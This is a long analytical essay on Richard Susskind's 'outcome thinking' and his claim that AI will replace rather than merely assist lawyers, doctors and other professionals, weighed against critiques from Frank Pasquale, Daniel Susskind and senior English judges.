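# Richard Susskind's outcome thinking: the claim that clients want outcomes, not professionals

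## What Susskind means by outcome thinking

Outcome thinking means judging a service or a machine by the result it delivers, however it does so. The term comes from Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, who uses it to argue that AI will take over much professional work. In 2017 he told a gathering of two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, recalls conceding that neurosurgeons are the best solution today for some health problems. He then predicted that in fifty years or so people would find it remarkable that anyone used to cut heads and bodies open. He aimed this at those in the room who saw the future of their field in robotic surgery. Susskind expected non-invasive treatments to replace surgery altogether, including surgery done by robots.

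Susskind took a law degree at Glasgow and then wrote an Oxford doctorate on AI and law, which the ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?* dates to 1986. In 1988 he and the Oxford academic Phillip Capper released an expert system for lawyers, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. He later spent 25 years as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, according to Millard's *Reflections on ‘How to Think About AI’* (2025).

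### The drill and the hole

The idea is much older than its name. Susskind (1996), in *The Future of Law*, begins with a story about a maker of power tools. Trainers show the company's new executives a slide of a gleaming electric drill and ask whether this is what the company sells. The executives suppose it is. The trainers then show them a slide of a neat hole in a wall and say that this is what the company sells, because few customers care much about drills.

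Susskind applied the story to lawyers. People who deal with the law usually want to make a will, get a divorce, recover a debt or settle a boundary dispute, and he thought they would accept almost any new way of doing so if it were "cheaper, quicker or better". He was wary even of the word "client" because it implies that someone has retained an adviser. He described the book as a broad-brush polemic and admitted that he welcomed most of the changes he was predicting, so readers may need to separate his forecasts from his preferences. The same caution applies to his later writing, where "clients want outcomes" is sometimes a description of clients and sometimes advice to professionals.

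Susskind did not invent the story and never claimed to. Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School made the saying famous among marketers and credited it to Leo McGinneva (also spelled McGivena). In *Adage*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2019) reports finding versions from 1946 and 1947 and thinks earlier ones probably exist.

Some marketers also object to the idea that people who buy drills want holes. Joho the Blog's *Holes, not drills* replaces the drill with a towel hook, whose buyer may want dry towels or to impress the in-laws. The hole is likewise one purpose in a chain, and the seller has chosen to stop there. That choice matters more for Susskind than for a toolmaker. Somebody who wants a divorce may want the decree, a fair share of the house, or to stay on speaking terms with the other parent of their children. A system that produces the paperwork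 delivers the decree, but perhaps neither of the other two.

### From lawyers to every profession

Susskind kept telling the drill story in talks for years, as the Law Society Gazette noted. He repeated it in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), which he wrote with his son Daniel Susskind, an economist. By then the toolmaker in the story had become Black & Decker, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Book Review* (2015). More importantly, the book covered eight professions, including medicine and architecture, rather than law alone. In a preface to the paperback, the Susskinds argued against the idea of the trusted adviser, saying that a reliable outcome matters more to clients than a relationship with their lawyer, as reported in Legal Futures' *Clients are drawn to the advice more than the adviser, says Susskind*.

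Susskind named the idea in his 2018 essay for the British Academy's review and gave examples from several professions. He wrote that people don't generally want architects but buildings that are durable, useful and beautiful, a standard he took from the Roman writer Vitruvius. Taxpayers want their financial information to reach the authorities in compliant form, rather than tax accountants. He had told a group of British generals that citizens want security rather than soldiers. Psychotherapists' patients want, "roughly speaking", peace of mind. People who go to court want their dispute settled fairly and for good, not the court itself. In a later variant, in HFW's *Industry Insights*, clients want their problems avoided or contained, rather than litigators.

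These cases are not equally strong. Tax is the easiest, because a return either complies with the rules or doesn't, and because Susskind could point to fifty million Americans who already filed with online tools, few of whom seemed to miss having an adviser. He hedges on psychotherapy. The case for courts depends largely on the word "fairly", which could describe either the decision or the hearing that led to it. If it describes the hearing, then the outcome includes part of the process.

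Susskind allows for some qualifications. Some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he says he struggles to find examples. A new method also has to be sustainable, and may need parts of the old system to supply it. And what clients want may differ from what they need. He considers these points peripheral to his main claim, so outcome thinking remains a strong presumption that professionals have the burden of rebutting.

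The essay contrasts outcome thinking with task-based thinking, in which people split a job into its present tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. A neurosurgeon thinks this way when wondering whether a robot could ever hold a scalpel steadily enough. Susskind objects that the neurosurgeon is assuming treatment will still require a scalpel.

### Chomsky and Kissinger

In his earlier work, Susskind mostly contrasted what professionals deliver with how they work. In *How to Think About AI: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2025), he applied the same contrast to AI. The first chapter, which also opens the Slovak edition, Susskind (2026), *Ako premýšľať o umelej inteligencii*, offers two ways of defining AI, by how it works or by what it can do. Susskind defines it by what it can do, while technologists mostly prefer to define it by how it works, using terms such as "neural networks" and "backpropagation"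 that few other people can follow.

In chapter 3, Susskind divides people into process thinkers and outcome thinkers. Process thinkers judge a service or a machine by how it works, for instance by whether it reasons as a person does. Michael Cross, reviewing *How to Think About AI* for the Law Society Gazette, writes that process thinkers are intrigued by the operational details of AI, while outcome thinkers are preoccupied with its overall impact. According to Publishers Weekly, Susskind's example of a process thinker is the linguist Noam Chomsky, and his example of an outcome thinker is Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

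Kissinger and Chomsky published essays on ChatGPT within weeks of each other in early 2023. The essays are more mixed than Lawson suggests in *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, which says that Kissinger "praises AI to the heavens" while Chomsky "thinks it's basically worthless".

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue from mechanism in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They argue that a language model picks statistical patterns out of enormous amounts of text, whereas a human mind works from small amounts of information and looks for explanations. Someone who understands why an apple falls can also say what would have happened without gravity. Prediction without this kind of explanation is pseudoscience, they write, "even when successful". This is clearly process thinking, because it gives the machine no credit for success. Yet they grant that such programs can help with computer programming,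 or with rhymes for light verse. They also use the mechanism to predict results, saying that a model may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Anyone can test that prediction by typing in the sentence.

Kissinger wrote *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* for The Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computing dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three rank the change with the invention of printing and call ChatGPT a "novel and spectacular achievement". But when they asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, only one title was real, with the wrong date, and the rest were convincing fabrications. They expect people to trust fluent answers too readily. They fear that critical thinking and writing may wither, and that power will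 concentrate among the few who control the best machines. They write that without guiding principles, humanity risks "domination or anarchy".

Kissinger also cares about process. One of his main worries in the essay is that these systems reach their answers by steps nobody can explain, so that human knowledge grows while human understanding does not. He and his co-authors want people to be able to challenge the workings of AI as well as its answers. He and Chomsky agree on the basic facts more than their roles in the book suggest, because both deny that the machine understands as a person does. For Chomsky and his colleagues, that more or less settles the matter, but Kissinger and his co-authors go on to ask what such a machine will do to diplomacy, schooling and democracy. He is an outcome thinker in this sense, which doesn't imply approval, since a person can think that effects are what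 count and find the likely effects alarming.

### Susskind's change of mind

Susskind now counts himself among the outcome thinkers, but Millard reports that for most of the 1980s he was, by his own description, "a fully paid-up member of the process-thinker camp". Expert systems rested on the process thinker's assumption that the way to get expert results from a computer was to find out how the expert reasons and write it down as rules. The 1988 system covered only the law of latent damage and came on floppy disks inside a book. Susskind said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets* that its decision tree had more than two million paths.

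Susskind came to see that this approach would not scale. He had already admitted in 1996 that in the mid-1980s he thought legal expert systems would soon be widely used, and he blamed the delay on technical, commercial and cultural causes. The AI that later impressed him relied on large amounts of data and processing power and did not retrace a lawyer's reasoning. He therefore calls the belief that a machine must copy how experts work to match their results "the AI fallacy".

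Susskind changed his mind for practical reasons, because copying experts proved too laborious and other methods then worked. That is decent evidence that expert results don't require humanlike reasoning. It doesn't settle whether knowing how a machine works can help us predict when it will fail.

### Two claims under one name

"Outcome thinking" has thus come to cover two claims that are easy to confuse, though neither implies the other. The first is that clients value the result, and value the professional only as a means to it. The second is that AI systems should be judged by what they produce, regardless of whether they reason like people. Morrison (2025), in his review *How to Think About AI*, moves from the first to the second in a single paragraph, which starts with a patient who cares more about better health than about the doctor and ends with the question of whether AI can truly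 reason.

A person can accept the claim about clients but reject the claim about machines, or the reverse. Suppose a woman who needs a scan read cares only about getting well and has no attachment to doctors. She still turns down a diagnostic program, because it matches patterns without knowing any anatomy and she doubts that it will cope with an unusual case. Her neighbour has looked at the program's record and accepts that it reads scans as well as any radiologist. He doesn't mind how it does so, but he still wants a doctor to sit down with him and take responsibility for what happens next.

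Susskind has come close to the neighbour's position himself. He told the American Arbitration Association interviewers that running his draft through an AI system would probably have improved it. He didn't do it because it felt like cheating, and he strongly wanted to tell readers that no part of the book was written by AI. He put this down to his romantic, irrational side and admitted that it resembled the attitude he criticises in lawyers. His defence was that more is at stake in resolving disputes publicly than in writing books. That may be true, but he still cared how his book was written, even though he thought AI would probably have made it better.

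The difference matters when people argue with Susskind. At a conference in Northern Ireland in 2022, a solicitor objected to the claim about clients, saying that his own clients want human empathy and connection in times of crisis and don't want to talk to a robot. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Warning* (2022), Susskind replied that it was an error to assume that future robots would mimic the lawyers of the past, which is a point about machines. He also said that future clients would want outcomes and would have no commitment to existing methods. This addresses the objection, but only by restating the claim the solicitor had questioned.

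The woman with the scan has a better case for asking about process when she has no good way to check the result. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality well even after receiving it, and much legal and medical advice fits that description. A client who loses a lawsuit often can't tell whether the lawyer was poor or the case was hopeless. For such a buyer, how the work is done may be the best available evidence about the outcome, so even someone who wants only results has a reason to ask about process.

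Susskind's argument about the future of work depends on both claims and on the difference between replacement and assistance. With replacement, the client gets the result without a professional in the traditional role, while with assistance the professional stays and works with AI. He also separates three uses of technology. Automation speeds up present work, as legal research software does. Innovation reaches the result in a new way, as when parties settle a dispute online instead of in a courtroom. Elimination removes the problem that called for the work, for example by preventing the dispute from arising.

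Daniel Susskind has named two ways in which work might stay human however good machines become. Preference limits apply to work that people prefer a person to do, as with the neighbour who wants to sit down with a doctor. Moral limits apply to work that people believe a person ought to do. Richard Susskind accepts that there may be some moral limits. In the ABA Journal's *The New Normal*, he called for public debate about which professional work should remain human even if machines can outperform us, and said that we surely don't want robots to decide when to switch off life support, or machines to pass life sentences.

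## Susskind's argument that AI will replace professionals, not just assist them

Susskind expects machines to take over most of professionals' current work in the long run, though he would keep a few decisions for human beings. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a paper that shares its title with their book, describes two possible futures. In one, professionals keep their roles and use technology to work more efficiently. In the other, increasingly capable systems gradually take over the work, either alone or used by people quite unlike today's doctors and lawyers. The Susskinds expect both to happen for some time and think replacement will eventually dominate. Susskind and Susskind (2017), in *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, had already predicted that people would neither need nor want doctors, teachers or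 lawyers "to work as they did in the 20th century".

Replacement in this sense can still leave people at work. A nurse using a diagnostic program to do what once required a specialist is an example, because the specialist's role fades. In the medium run, the Susskinds expected professionals to move into new roles and did not expect mass unemployment.

### The argument and its premises

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

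1. Clients value the outcome of professional work.
2. The professional is one means to that outcome, and there may be others.
3. Once a system delivers the outcome reliably, and does so more cheaply, better, faster or more conveniently, the market will switch to it.
4. AI systems will reach that point for much professional work.
5. Clients will therefore get much of what they want without a professional in the traditional role.

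Susskind claims that AI will replace professionals if it becomes good enough at delivering the outcomes clients want. A solicitor who kept all her clients this year hasn't refuted this, because Susskind can answer that the systems aren't good enough yet. They also wouldn't have to outperform the best professionals, since a system that only matched a competent solicitor could attract clients by charging less.

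Susskind's conclusion that AI will replace professionals depends on four premises: clients can have the outcome they want without a professional, AI systems can deliver it, clients can tell when they have received it, and the law lets them switch to AI.

Susskind writes most about what systems can deliver, but his other premises can be false even if he is right about that. One is that clients can recognize a good outcome. A man who buys a defective will from a website may never learn of the defect, because it comes to light after his death. Clients who can't judge quality may stay with poor lawyers out of habit or switch to a poor system because it is cheap. If they switch, the market moves as Susskind predicted, but they are worse off.

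In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, Susskind complained about American rules against the unauthorised practice of law. He said that lawyers were surviving partly because they had pulled up the drawbridge, which he called intolerable. This is a reason to change the rules, but not evidence that legislators will. In *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)*, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss a report arguing that structural features of law may stop AI from making legal services cheaper, despite its impressive capabilities.

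Susskind also argues that for people who have no lawyer at all, a system only has to be better than nothing. He distinguishes their unmet legal needs from needs that lawyers meet badly. Millard quotes his remark that most people on earth can't afford legal or medical help. This may be the best reason to build such systems, but it isn't an example of replacement, because these people didn't have a professional in the first place.

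### Why he rejects task-based thinking

Task-based thinking reassures professionals when they can list many tasks that machines can't do. Susskind notes that most reports on the future of work encourage them by counting tasks in the same way. He thinks "Which tasks can machines do?" is the wrong question, and he uses court lawyers to explain why.

In an online court, the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a binding decision. Lawyers say no robot could stand up before a judge and argue a case, and in 2018 Susskind agreed that this was "light years" away. But this doesn't matter in an online court, because nobody gives a closing speech.

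Susskind (2020) describes the design more fully in *The Future of Courts*. There would be no oral hearing, even by video. Before a case reached the judge, software would help people understand their entitlements, organise their evidence and make their arguments, and case officers could offer mediation. Solicitors do much of this today for people who can pay.

An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose a householder claims £3,000 from a builder over a leaking roof, and her lawyer has ten tasks. Software can do four of them: sort the documents, research the law, calculate the sum owed and draft the claim. The lawyer must still negotiate with the builder, prepare the householder to give evidence, attend a preliminary hearing, question the builder, answer the judge's questions and make a closing speech. Anyone counting tasks would conclude that the lawyer keeps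 60 per cent of the job. Now suppose the court starts to decide such claims on written submissions, so that only the negotiation remains for the lawyer. Her lawyer's share has fallen to 10 per cent of the original ten tasks without any improvement in the software.

The illustration assumes that the householder does as well on paper as she would in a courtroom. If the builder is lying about the work, questioning him may be the only way to expose the lie, and a court that drops the questioning may reach a different result. The new procedure also creates work, since somebody has to design the forms and check the software.

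Online courts are a good example of how a task can disappear without a machine learning to do it, but a weaker example of replacement. The judge is still human, and a party with money can still pay a lawyer to write the submissions. The state also decides whether to hold hearings, and a litigant who would prefer one can't go elsewhere, so the change is little evidence of what clients would choose.

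In their 2018 paper, Susskind and Susskind recommend thinking about tasks instead of jobs, because people who think about jobs imagine a robot suddenly replacing a lawyer. A few months later, Richard Susskind called task-based thinking "deeply flawed". The two positions are compatible if a list of tasks is useful for following how a job changes from year to year, but a poor guide to what happens when somebody redesigns the whole service.

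### Automation, innovation and elimination

Susskind thinks that people who count tasks see only automation, one of his three uses of technology. He regards nearly all legal technology so far as automation, including the video hearings that courts adopted during the pandemic. He wrote that moving the existing court system onto Zoom was no "shift in paradigm". In Lippe's *Richard Susskind Q&A*, his example of automation is a lawyer meeting a client by video, and his example of innovation is a client producing a document online without a lawyer.

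Elimination goes further. In a review for Legal Cheek, Botsford retells Susskind's story of the 1890s, when horse manure was piling up in the world's cities. The problem was solved when cars replaced the horses, not by a better machine for clearing manure.

The legal equivalent is preventing disputes. According to Axiom's *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), chief executives told Susskind that they want their legal departments to keep them out of trouble. He imagines AI agents that search a company's data for early signs of a cartel or a wrongful dismissal, and software that makes some breaches impossible, just as a solitaire app blocks illegal moves.

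Preventing legal problems fits outcome thinking well, because hardly anyone would rather have a lawsuit than avoid one. But prevention may not leave less work for lawyers. Botsford expects new problems to replace those that vanish. Cars, for example, led to a century of legal disputes over collisions. Susskind's argument therefore holds only if machines also handle much of the new work.

### The AI fallacy and "not-us thinking"

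Susskind illustrates the AI fallacy with his own mistake about chess. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues thought that no computer would beat a world chess champion, because champions couldn't explain their intuition and so nobody could write it down as rules. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores perhaps a hundred in a turn, so it didn't need Kasparov's intuition written down as rules.

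This removes one reason for thinking that machines can't match experts. It doesn't show that they will in every field, because refuting one argument against a claim isn't evidence for it. IBM could also easily tell that its unfamiliar method worked, because the machine won. When a good result is harder to identify, as with advice on whether to sue, it is harder to tell whether a different method has produced one.

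Susskind also has an explanation for why professionals resist, which he calls "not-us thinking". He and Daniel found that each profession they studied saw more scope for AI in the others than in itself. In the passage Lawson quotes, doctors recommend AI for law and accounting but resist it in health care, while lawyers think auditors and journalists are ripe for displacement. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, relates this thinking to two biases. People judge evidence in ways that serve their own interests, and they hate losing what they have, such as a career they have built over years.

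Each profession claims that the others are easier to replace, and they can't all be right. But that doesn't show which of them are wrong, and people do know details of their own work that outsiders miss. A lawyer's motive for making an argument also doesn't show that the argument is bad. Ethics Unwrapped points out that critics of AI hype make the same charge of self-interest against the people who sell AI, so it is probably best to ignore both sides' motives.

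### The trusted adviser

Susskind argues that the many professionals who insist clients will always need a trusted adviser, someone both expert and sympathetic, are confusing means with ends. In his view, clients trust a lawyer because they need good advice and can't get it any other way. He would replace that trust with confidence that a system is reliable, which he called "quasi trust" in his interview with Lippe. He accepts that this falls short of the utmost good faith that clients expect from a human professional.

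Susskind has a good answer to anyone who values an adviser only for advice, but he doesn't yet have one for the client who wants somebody on her side. The adviser is part of what she wants, so calling the adviser a means to an end assumes that she is mistaken about what she wants. His concession about good faith makes this objection harder to answer. A client who replaces an adviser who owes her a duty with a reliable system may be making a sensible choice, but she is buying a different service.

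A contributor from Lawpath, an online legal service, recalls in the Law Gazette that the company found little interest in a product that offered customers software without human help. It succeeded by combining software with human lawyers. This is one company's experience, and its customers may only have doubted the software, in which case better software would win them over, or they may have wanted a person regardless.

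Susskind supports his reply with Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that consumption is the sole purpose of production, and that the producer's interest matters only so far as it serves the consumer's. Susskind therefore sides with patients over doctors and with clients over lawyers, and writes that "it is not the purpose of ill health to keep doctors employed." If an affordable vaccine prevented all cancers, he asks, would we restrict it to protect the livelihood and self-esteem of oncologists? He thinks we would instead sensitively phase out their branch of medicine.

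Few people would disagree with Susskind about the vaccine. The example shows that a professional's income is a poor reason to withhold something better, and some professionals need reminding of that. But Susskind has chosen a case in which all four of his premises hold: the vaccine works, people can see that it works, nothing prevents them from taking it, and nobody wants to see an oncologist for its own sake. Citing Smith doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who defends the trusted adviser on the grounds that clients want one is already arguing from the consumer's interest.

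### Judgement

In September 2026, Susskind published a 30th-anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, which leaves the 1996 text unaltered and adds a new introductory chapter and commentary. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports that Susskind uses the edition to address what many lawyers consider the "killer objection", that machines can't exercise judgement. Susskind answers that judgement is a human process for managing uncertainty, and that asking whether a machine has it is a little like asking whether submarines can swim. He argues that machines handle uncertainty by drawing on vast amounts of data, while people rely on their own modest experience, so the objection "falls away".

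He and Daniel asked a harder question in their 2018 paper, which was whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person. They said that in many cases it could, and gave the example of a Stanford system that searched 129,450 past cases for similarities to a photograph of a skin lesion and identified cancer as accurately as leading dermatologists. In 2026 Richard asks whether machines can handle uncertainty at all, and answers "manifestly and absolutely" yes. This is a much easier test, which even a tossed coin passes in a sense. Clients need to know how well the machine handles uncertainty, and the comparison with dermatologists is better evidence of that than any general point about the nature of judgement.

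A skin lesion is also a fairly simple case, because it either is cancerous or isn't. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to sue her brother over their late mother's house. A system with data on thousands of similar cases may well estimate her chances in court better than her solicitor. She also doesn't know whether the money is worth the quarrel. A system might help her think about this, but it can't learn from other families' records how much she cares about her brother. Susskind's reply deals well with estimating her chances but doesn't address whether she should sue if it means a quarrel.

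### His forecasts

Little about the future follows from the argument until someone puts a date on step 4. Millard reports that in *How to Think About AI* (2025), Susskind wrote that people should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something near it, to arrive between 2030 and 2035. He did not regard this as guaranteed. The 2026 edition defines AGI as systems that are apparently as capable as people at every task requiring our full range of cognitive skills. This definition fits outcome thinking because it requires only that the machines match human output.

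In his most specific forecast, which doesn't depend on AGI, Susskind expects that by the early 2030s generative AI will be reliable for most practical purposes and most systems will no longer need human supervision. He writes that keeping a person in the loop would more likely make the results worse. In his view, the finest lawyers might still find work in critical situations, but others would do better to build legal AI systems than to compete with them.

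Susskind's predicted dates have moved slightly. In June 2025 he told the American Arbitration Association interviewers that he believed entirely reliable systems would arrive by 2030. Around the time he stepped down as adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, he said the legal world could be "turned on its head" by 2030, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future*. He now places the upheaval in the 2030s. He has long held that people overestimate the short-term effects of AI and underestimate the long-term ones. He also separates the advance of technology, which he considers exponential, from its adoption, which he calls jagged. Even if he is right about what machines will be able to do in 2032, clients and courts may take much longer to rely on them.

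### The limits he accepts

The three limits that Susskind granted in 2018 deserve more weight than he gave them. On sustainability, Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicts AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it. Sales wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it. If he is right, a profession that hands its junior work to machines may run short of people able to check them. This shortage would not matter if machines came to need no supervision, as Susskind forecasts, but then a great deal depends on his forecast being correct.

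Susskind illustrates the gap between what clients want and what they need with Apple co-founder Steve Jobs's remark that people don't know what they want until you show it to them. The remark supports his argument when clients stay with lawyers because they can't imagine an alternative. But it also weakens his argument when clients leave lawyers for something cheaper, because the switch wouldn't be good evidence that they got what they needed.

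Susskind did not accept that courtrooms in general were an example of a process that is valuable in itself. Yet the test of a good court system in his 2020 essay has seven elements, including fair decisions, fair process and transparency. He might say that fair process and transparency matter because they lead to better decisions, but he lists them separately. In the same essay he urged caution about holding jury trials by video, partly because he feared that jurors would not engage as fully with one another and with the case.

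In 2026 he went further and suggested that criminal law might be different, though only because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". He had struggled to find an example of this kind eight years earlier. It is hard to see why the exception should apply only to criminal law. People might feel the same about a hearing to decide whether a child should be taken from her parents, but Susskind expects even family law to change, with help from systems that detect and express emotion.

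## The case that the professional is part of what people need

Richard Susskind accepts that society may want human beings in criminal trials for their own sake, but he treats this as an exception. Others think such cases are common. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who studies technology, argues that professionals help people decide what they want, so there is often no settled outcome for a machine to deliver. Daniel Susskind, who co-wrote *The Future of the Professions* with his father, argues that people may value how a service works as well as what it achieves. Some judges and lawyers expect AI to do much of the work but want trained people to check it and take responsibility for it.

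### Pasquale on outcomes that nobody has settled

Pasquale reviewed the book in *Automating the Professions* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2016). He takes the book's logic to be that machines will watch what professionals do, record their outputs and reproduce them. This is a little unfair, since the Susskinds expect machines to get results by quite different methods, but his main objection doesn't depend on it. He writes that the Susskinds "conflate the professional role with the delivery of expertise". Professionals also have to handle conflicts of values that more information won't resolve, and people insist that a human being take direct responsibility for such decisions. In his view, this is the main reason society lets professionals partly govern themselves.

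Pasquale adds that "frequently task definition is a critical part of the job itself." In Susskind's story about the drill, the customer already knows where the hole should go. Pasquale is interested in clients who haven't decided what they want done, or whose decision also affects other people.

His medical example is the choice between extending a patient's life and protecting the quality of the time that remains. For a man of eighty with advanced cancer, another course of treatment might give him three more months, mostly in hospital. Susskind says that patients want health, but neither choice will restore this man's health. The man may at first want every possible treatment, then realise after talking to his doctor and his daughter that he would rather be at home for a wedding in May. A system designed to maximise survival would have chosen the treatment before anyone asked him what he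 wanted.

Pasquale's legal example comes from the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Some insurance plans cover only a limited network of doctors, which raises the question of whether 25 miles, or 50, is too far to ask a policyholder to travel to see a gastroenterologist. The answer depends on local roads, buses and car ownership, and also on how much inconvenience patients should bear to keep insurance cheap. Americans disagree about that, which is partly why the law is so complicated, and the lawyers and officials who argue over the distance rule are still deciding what the outcome should be.

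A lawyer also has duties to people other than the client. Pasquale mentions the conflict between fighting hard for a client and serving as an officer of the court. A client who wants to win might want a damaging document to disappear. A lawyer who refuses to hide it denies her that outcome, and most other people are glad that lawyers behave this way. Susskind quotes Adam Smith, who puts the consumer's interest above the producer's, but here the consumer's interest conflicts with the public's.

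The same problem affects Susskind's hope that software will make some breaches of the law impossible. Pasquale imagines red-light cameras that take fines straight from drivers' accounts, with no right of appeal. They would put some traffic lawyers out of work, but they would also fine a driver who crossed the line to let an ambulance pass. He warns that perfect enforcement could seriously harm protesters and people whom existing laws already treat badly.

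Susskind's best reply is to separate choosing a goal from reaching it. The patient should decide about his treatment, and legislators or regulators should decide about the 50 miles. A doctor has no special authority on what makes life worth living. A system could explain the likely results of each choice, ask the patient what he would most hate to miss, and help carry out his decision. Susskind could add that many clients, such as a plumber who wants a customer to pay a £2,000 invoice, have no such conflict and don't need help discovering their values.

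This works well for the plumber but less well for the man with cancer, because his wishes took shape during the conversation, and whoever he talks to will influence them. If he talks to a system, the company that built it also has some influence. Pasquale points out that companies often keep their data and code secret, so that outsiders can't challenge them.

### Where AI has overtaken the review

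Pasquale's claims about what software couldn't do are also now mostly of historical interest. He expected conflicting rights, unusual facts and open-ended laws to remain "excessively difficult to automate for the foreseeable future". AI now researches and drafts legal arguments about all three. In August 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that lawyers have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI (Neilson, 2026).

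Pasquale said he would worry about anyone who used an app to sue a major corporation, because a human defence lawyer would probably outmanoeuvre the claimant and a court might penalise a frivolous claim. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales has since authorised Garfield, a firm whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts and guides them through the small claims process up to trial. Legal Futures' *Generative AI a "systemic risk" to legal sector* (2026) reports that the regulator had authorised a second technology-only firm by October 2026. Software can now take a contract claim to court, though recovering an unpaid invoice is much easier than suing a multinational.

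He doubted that diagnostic machines were imminent, because American regulators had just acted against companies whose mole-checking apps lacked evidence. By 2018 the Susskinds could cite the Stanford system that matched dermatologists. He also asked how an expert system would explain its answer to a client or a judge. Chatbots now explain their answers in plain English, although the explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. His doubts about robot surgeons concern manual skill, so progress in language models doesn't resolve them.

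None of this resolves the conflicts of values. A chatbot can say whether 50 miles is too far to travel and give sensible reasons, but neither the insurer nor the patient has agreed to accept its answer.

### Daniel Susskind's limits

Daniel Susskind assumes far more capable machines than Pasquale does. He asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. His economic answer is that it could still be efficient to leave people the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest, though he warns that the wages might be too low to live on. His other answers concern what people value, and in them he gives much more weight to process than his father does.

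He bases his preference limits on three kinds of reason for wanting a person to do the work. Some are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a human painted it, and a similar taste helps sell hand-tailored suits. Others concern achievement, because people enjoy watching someone push against human limits.

Chess is his best example of achievement. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still sponsor tournaments, or even play, if people thought the best player was a machine. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team, and for a time such teams seemed able to beat a machine playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after a day of training against itself, beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one. Daniel Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds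 anything. Yet chess became more popular than it had been since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972, because people still wanted to watch people play.

Chess is good evidence that a preference for human beings can survive even when machines are far better. But it is much weaker evidence about lawyers, because chess fans pay for the contest itself. A lawyer's client is more like someone playing chess by post, under rules that allow outside help, who needs a winning move. That player would do much better to ask a program than a grandmaster.

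The remaining preference reasons concern empathy, and Daniel Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from sharing the feeling. Machines have become good at understanding feelings, and some can tell a smile of real joy from a polite one better than people can. He sees no progress on sharing feelings, and expects none unless machines become conscious in some sense. He also thinks that professionals exaggerate how often empathy matters. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts because they wanted to pay for their goods, not chat with a cashier. But a person who is dying may want somebody to feel for her.

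A solicitor might notice that a man going through a divorce is too angry to think about a reasonable offer, and suggest waiting until Monday. That takes understanding, and a machine might do it just as well. If he also wants her to feel sorry for him, a machine can't give him that. But he may prefer to get sympathy from his sister, who won't charge him for it.

Susskind's moral limits cover work such as passing a serious sentence or making a life-or-death medical decision. Some people defend these limits because they believe only humans can exercise moral judgement, others because they believe only humans can bear responsibility. Another argument is that a person facing judgement deserves a judge who shares their capacity to reason.

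Senior English judges hold similar views. Vos said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). He also asked when people should be able to consent to a machine's decision. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, would never let AI replace human judges.

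Vos's question about consent shows how the two kinds of limit differ. If a defendant would be happy for a machine to sentence him, the preference limit no longer applies in his case, but the moral limit may, because other people can still think it wrong for the state to punish him that way.

### How long the limits would last

Daniel Susskind doubts that the limits he identifies are permanent. Few people would insist on a human professional no matter what they had to give up. Suppose a patient prefers a human surgeon when surgeon and machine both succeed in 95 operations out of 100. If the machine improves to 99, choosing the human means a 5 in 100 risk of failure instead of 1 in 100, and she may well change her mind. Tastes can also reverse, and people might one day value a piece of music precisely because an AI composed it.

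He thinks moral limits are vulnerable in the same way if the moral view behind them gives any weight to outcomes. At some point the machine's results would be good enough to outweigh everything else. Only a view that ignores outcomes altogether could justify keeping the limits however good the results became, and he expects even people who hold such a view to waver as the results improve.

This argument assumes that outcomes can keep improving, but some can't. A criminal court can't do better than reach the right verdict every time. A woman might accept up to five extra wrong verdicts in a hundred trials to keep human judges. If those judges get only three wrong, she would keep them even if a machine got none wrong, although she cares about outcomes. Where human performance is already close to the best possible, moral limits could therefore last longer than Daniel Susskind suggests.

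Richard Susskind could accept most of his son's argument. He predicts that clients will switch when the alternative is good enough, and Daniel explains why a taste for human professionals might not stop them. Richard has a harder time defending the claim that anyone who insists on a human adviser is confusing means with ends. Some clients do make this mistake, but the dying woman wants company as an end in itself.

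### A smaller profession to check the machines

Lord Sales wants to keep human experts because he thinks someone must be able to check the machines. In his November 2026 speech he described how junior lawyers learn from the routine work that AI is taking over. They read fifty cases and begin to sense which ones matter, or they draft a note and someone more experienced criticises it in detail. A firm that eliminates this work may become more productive this year while failing to develop its people "for 10 years to come", as Hilborne reports. Judges who stop researching and writing would also lose their skills, and then be unable to check AI-written judgments.

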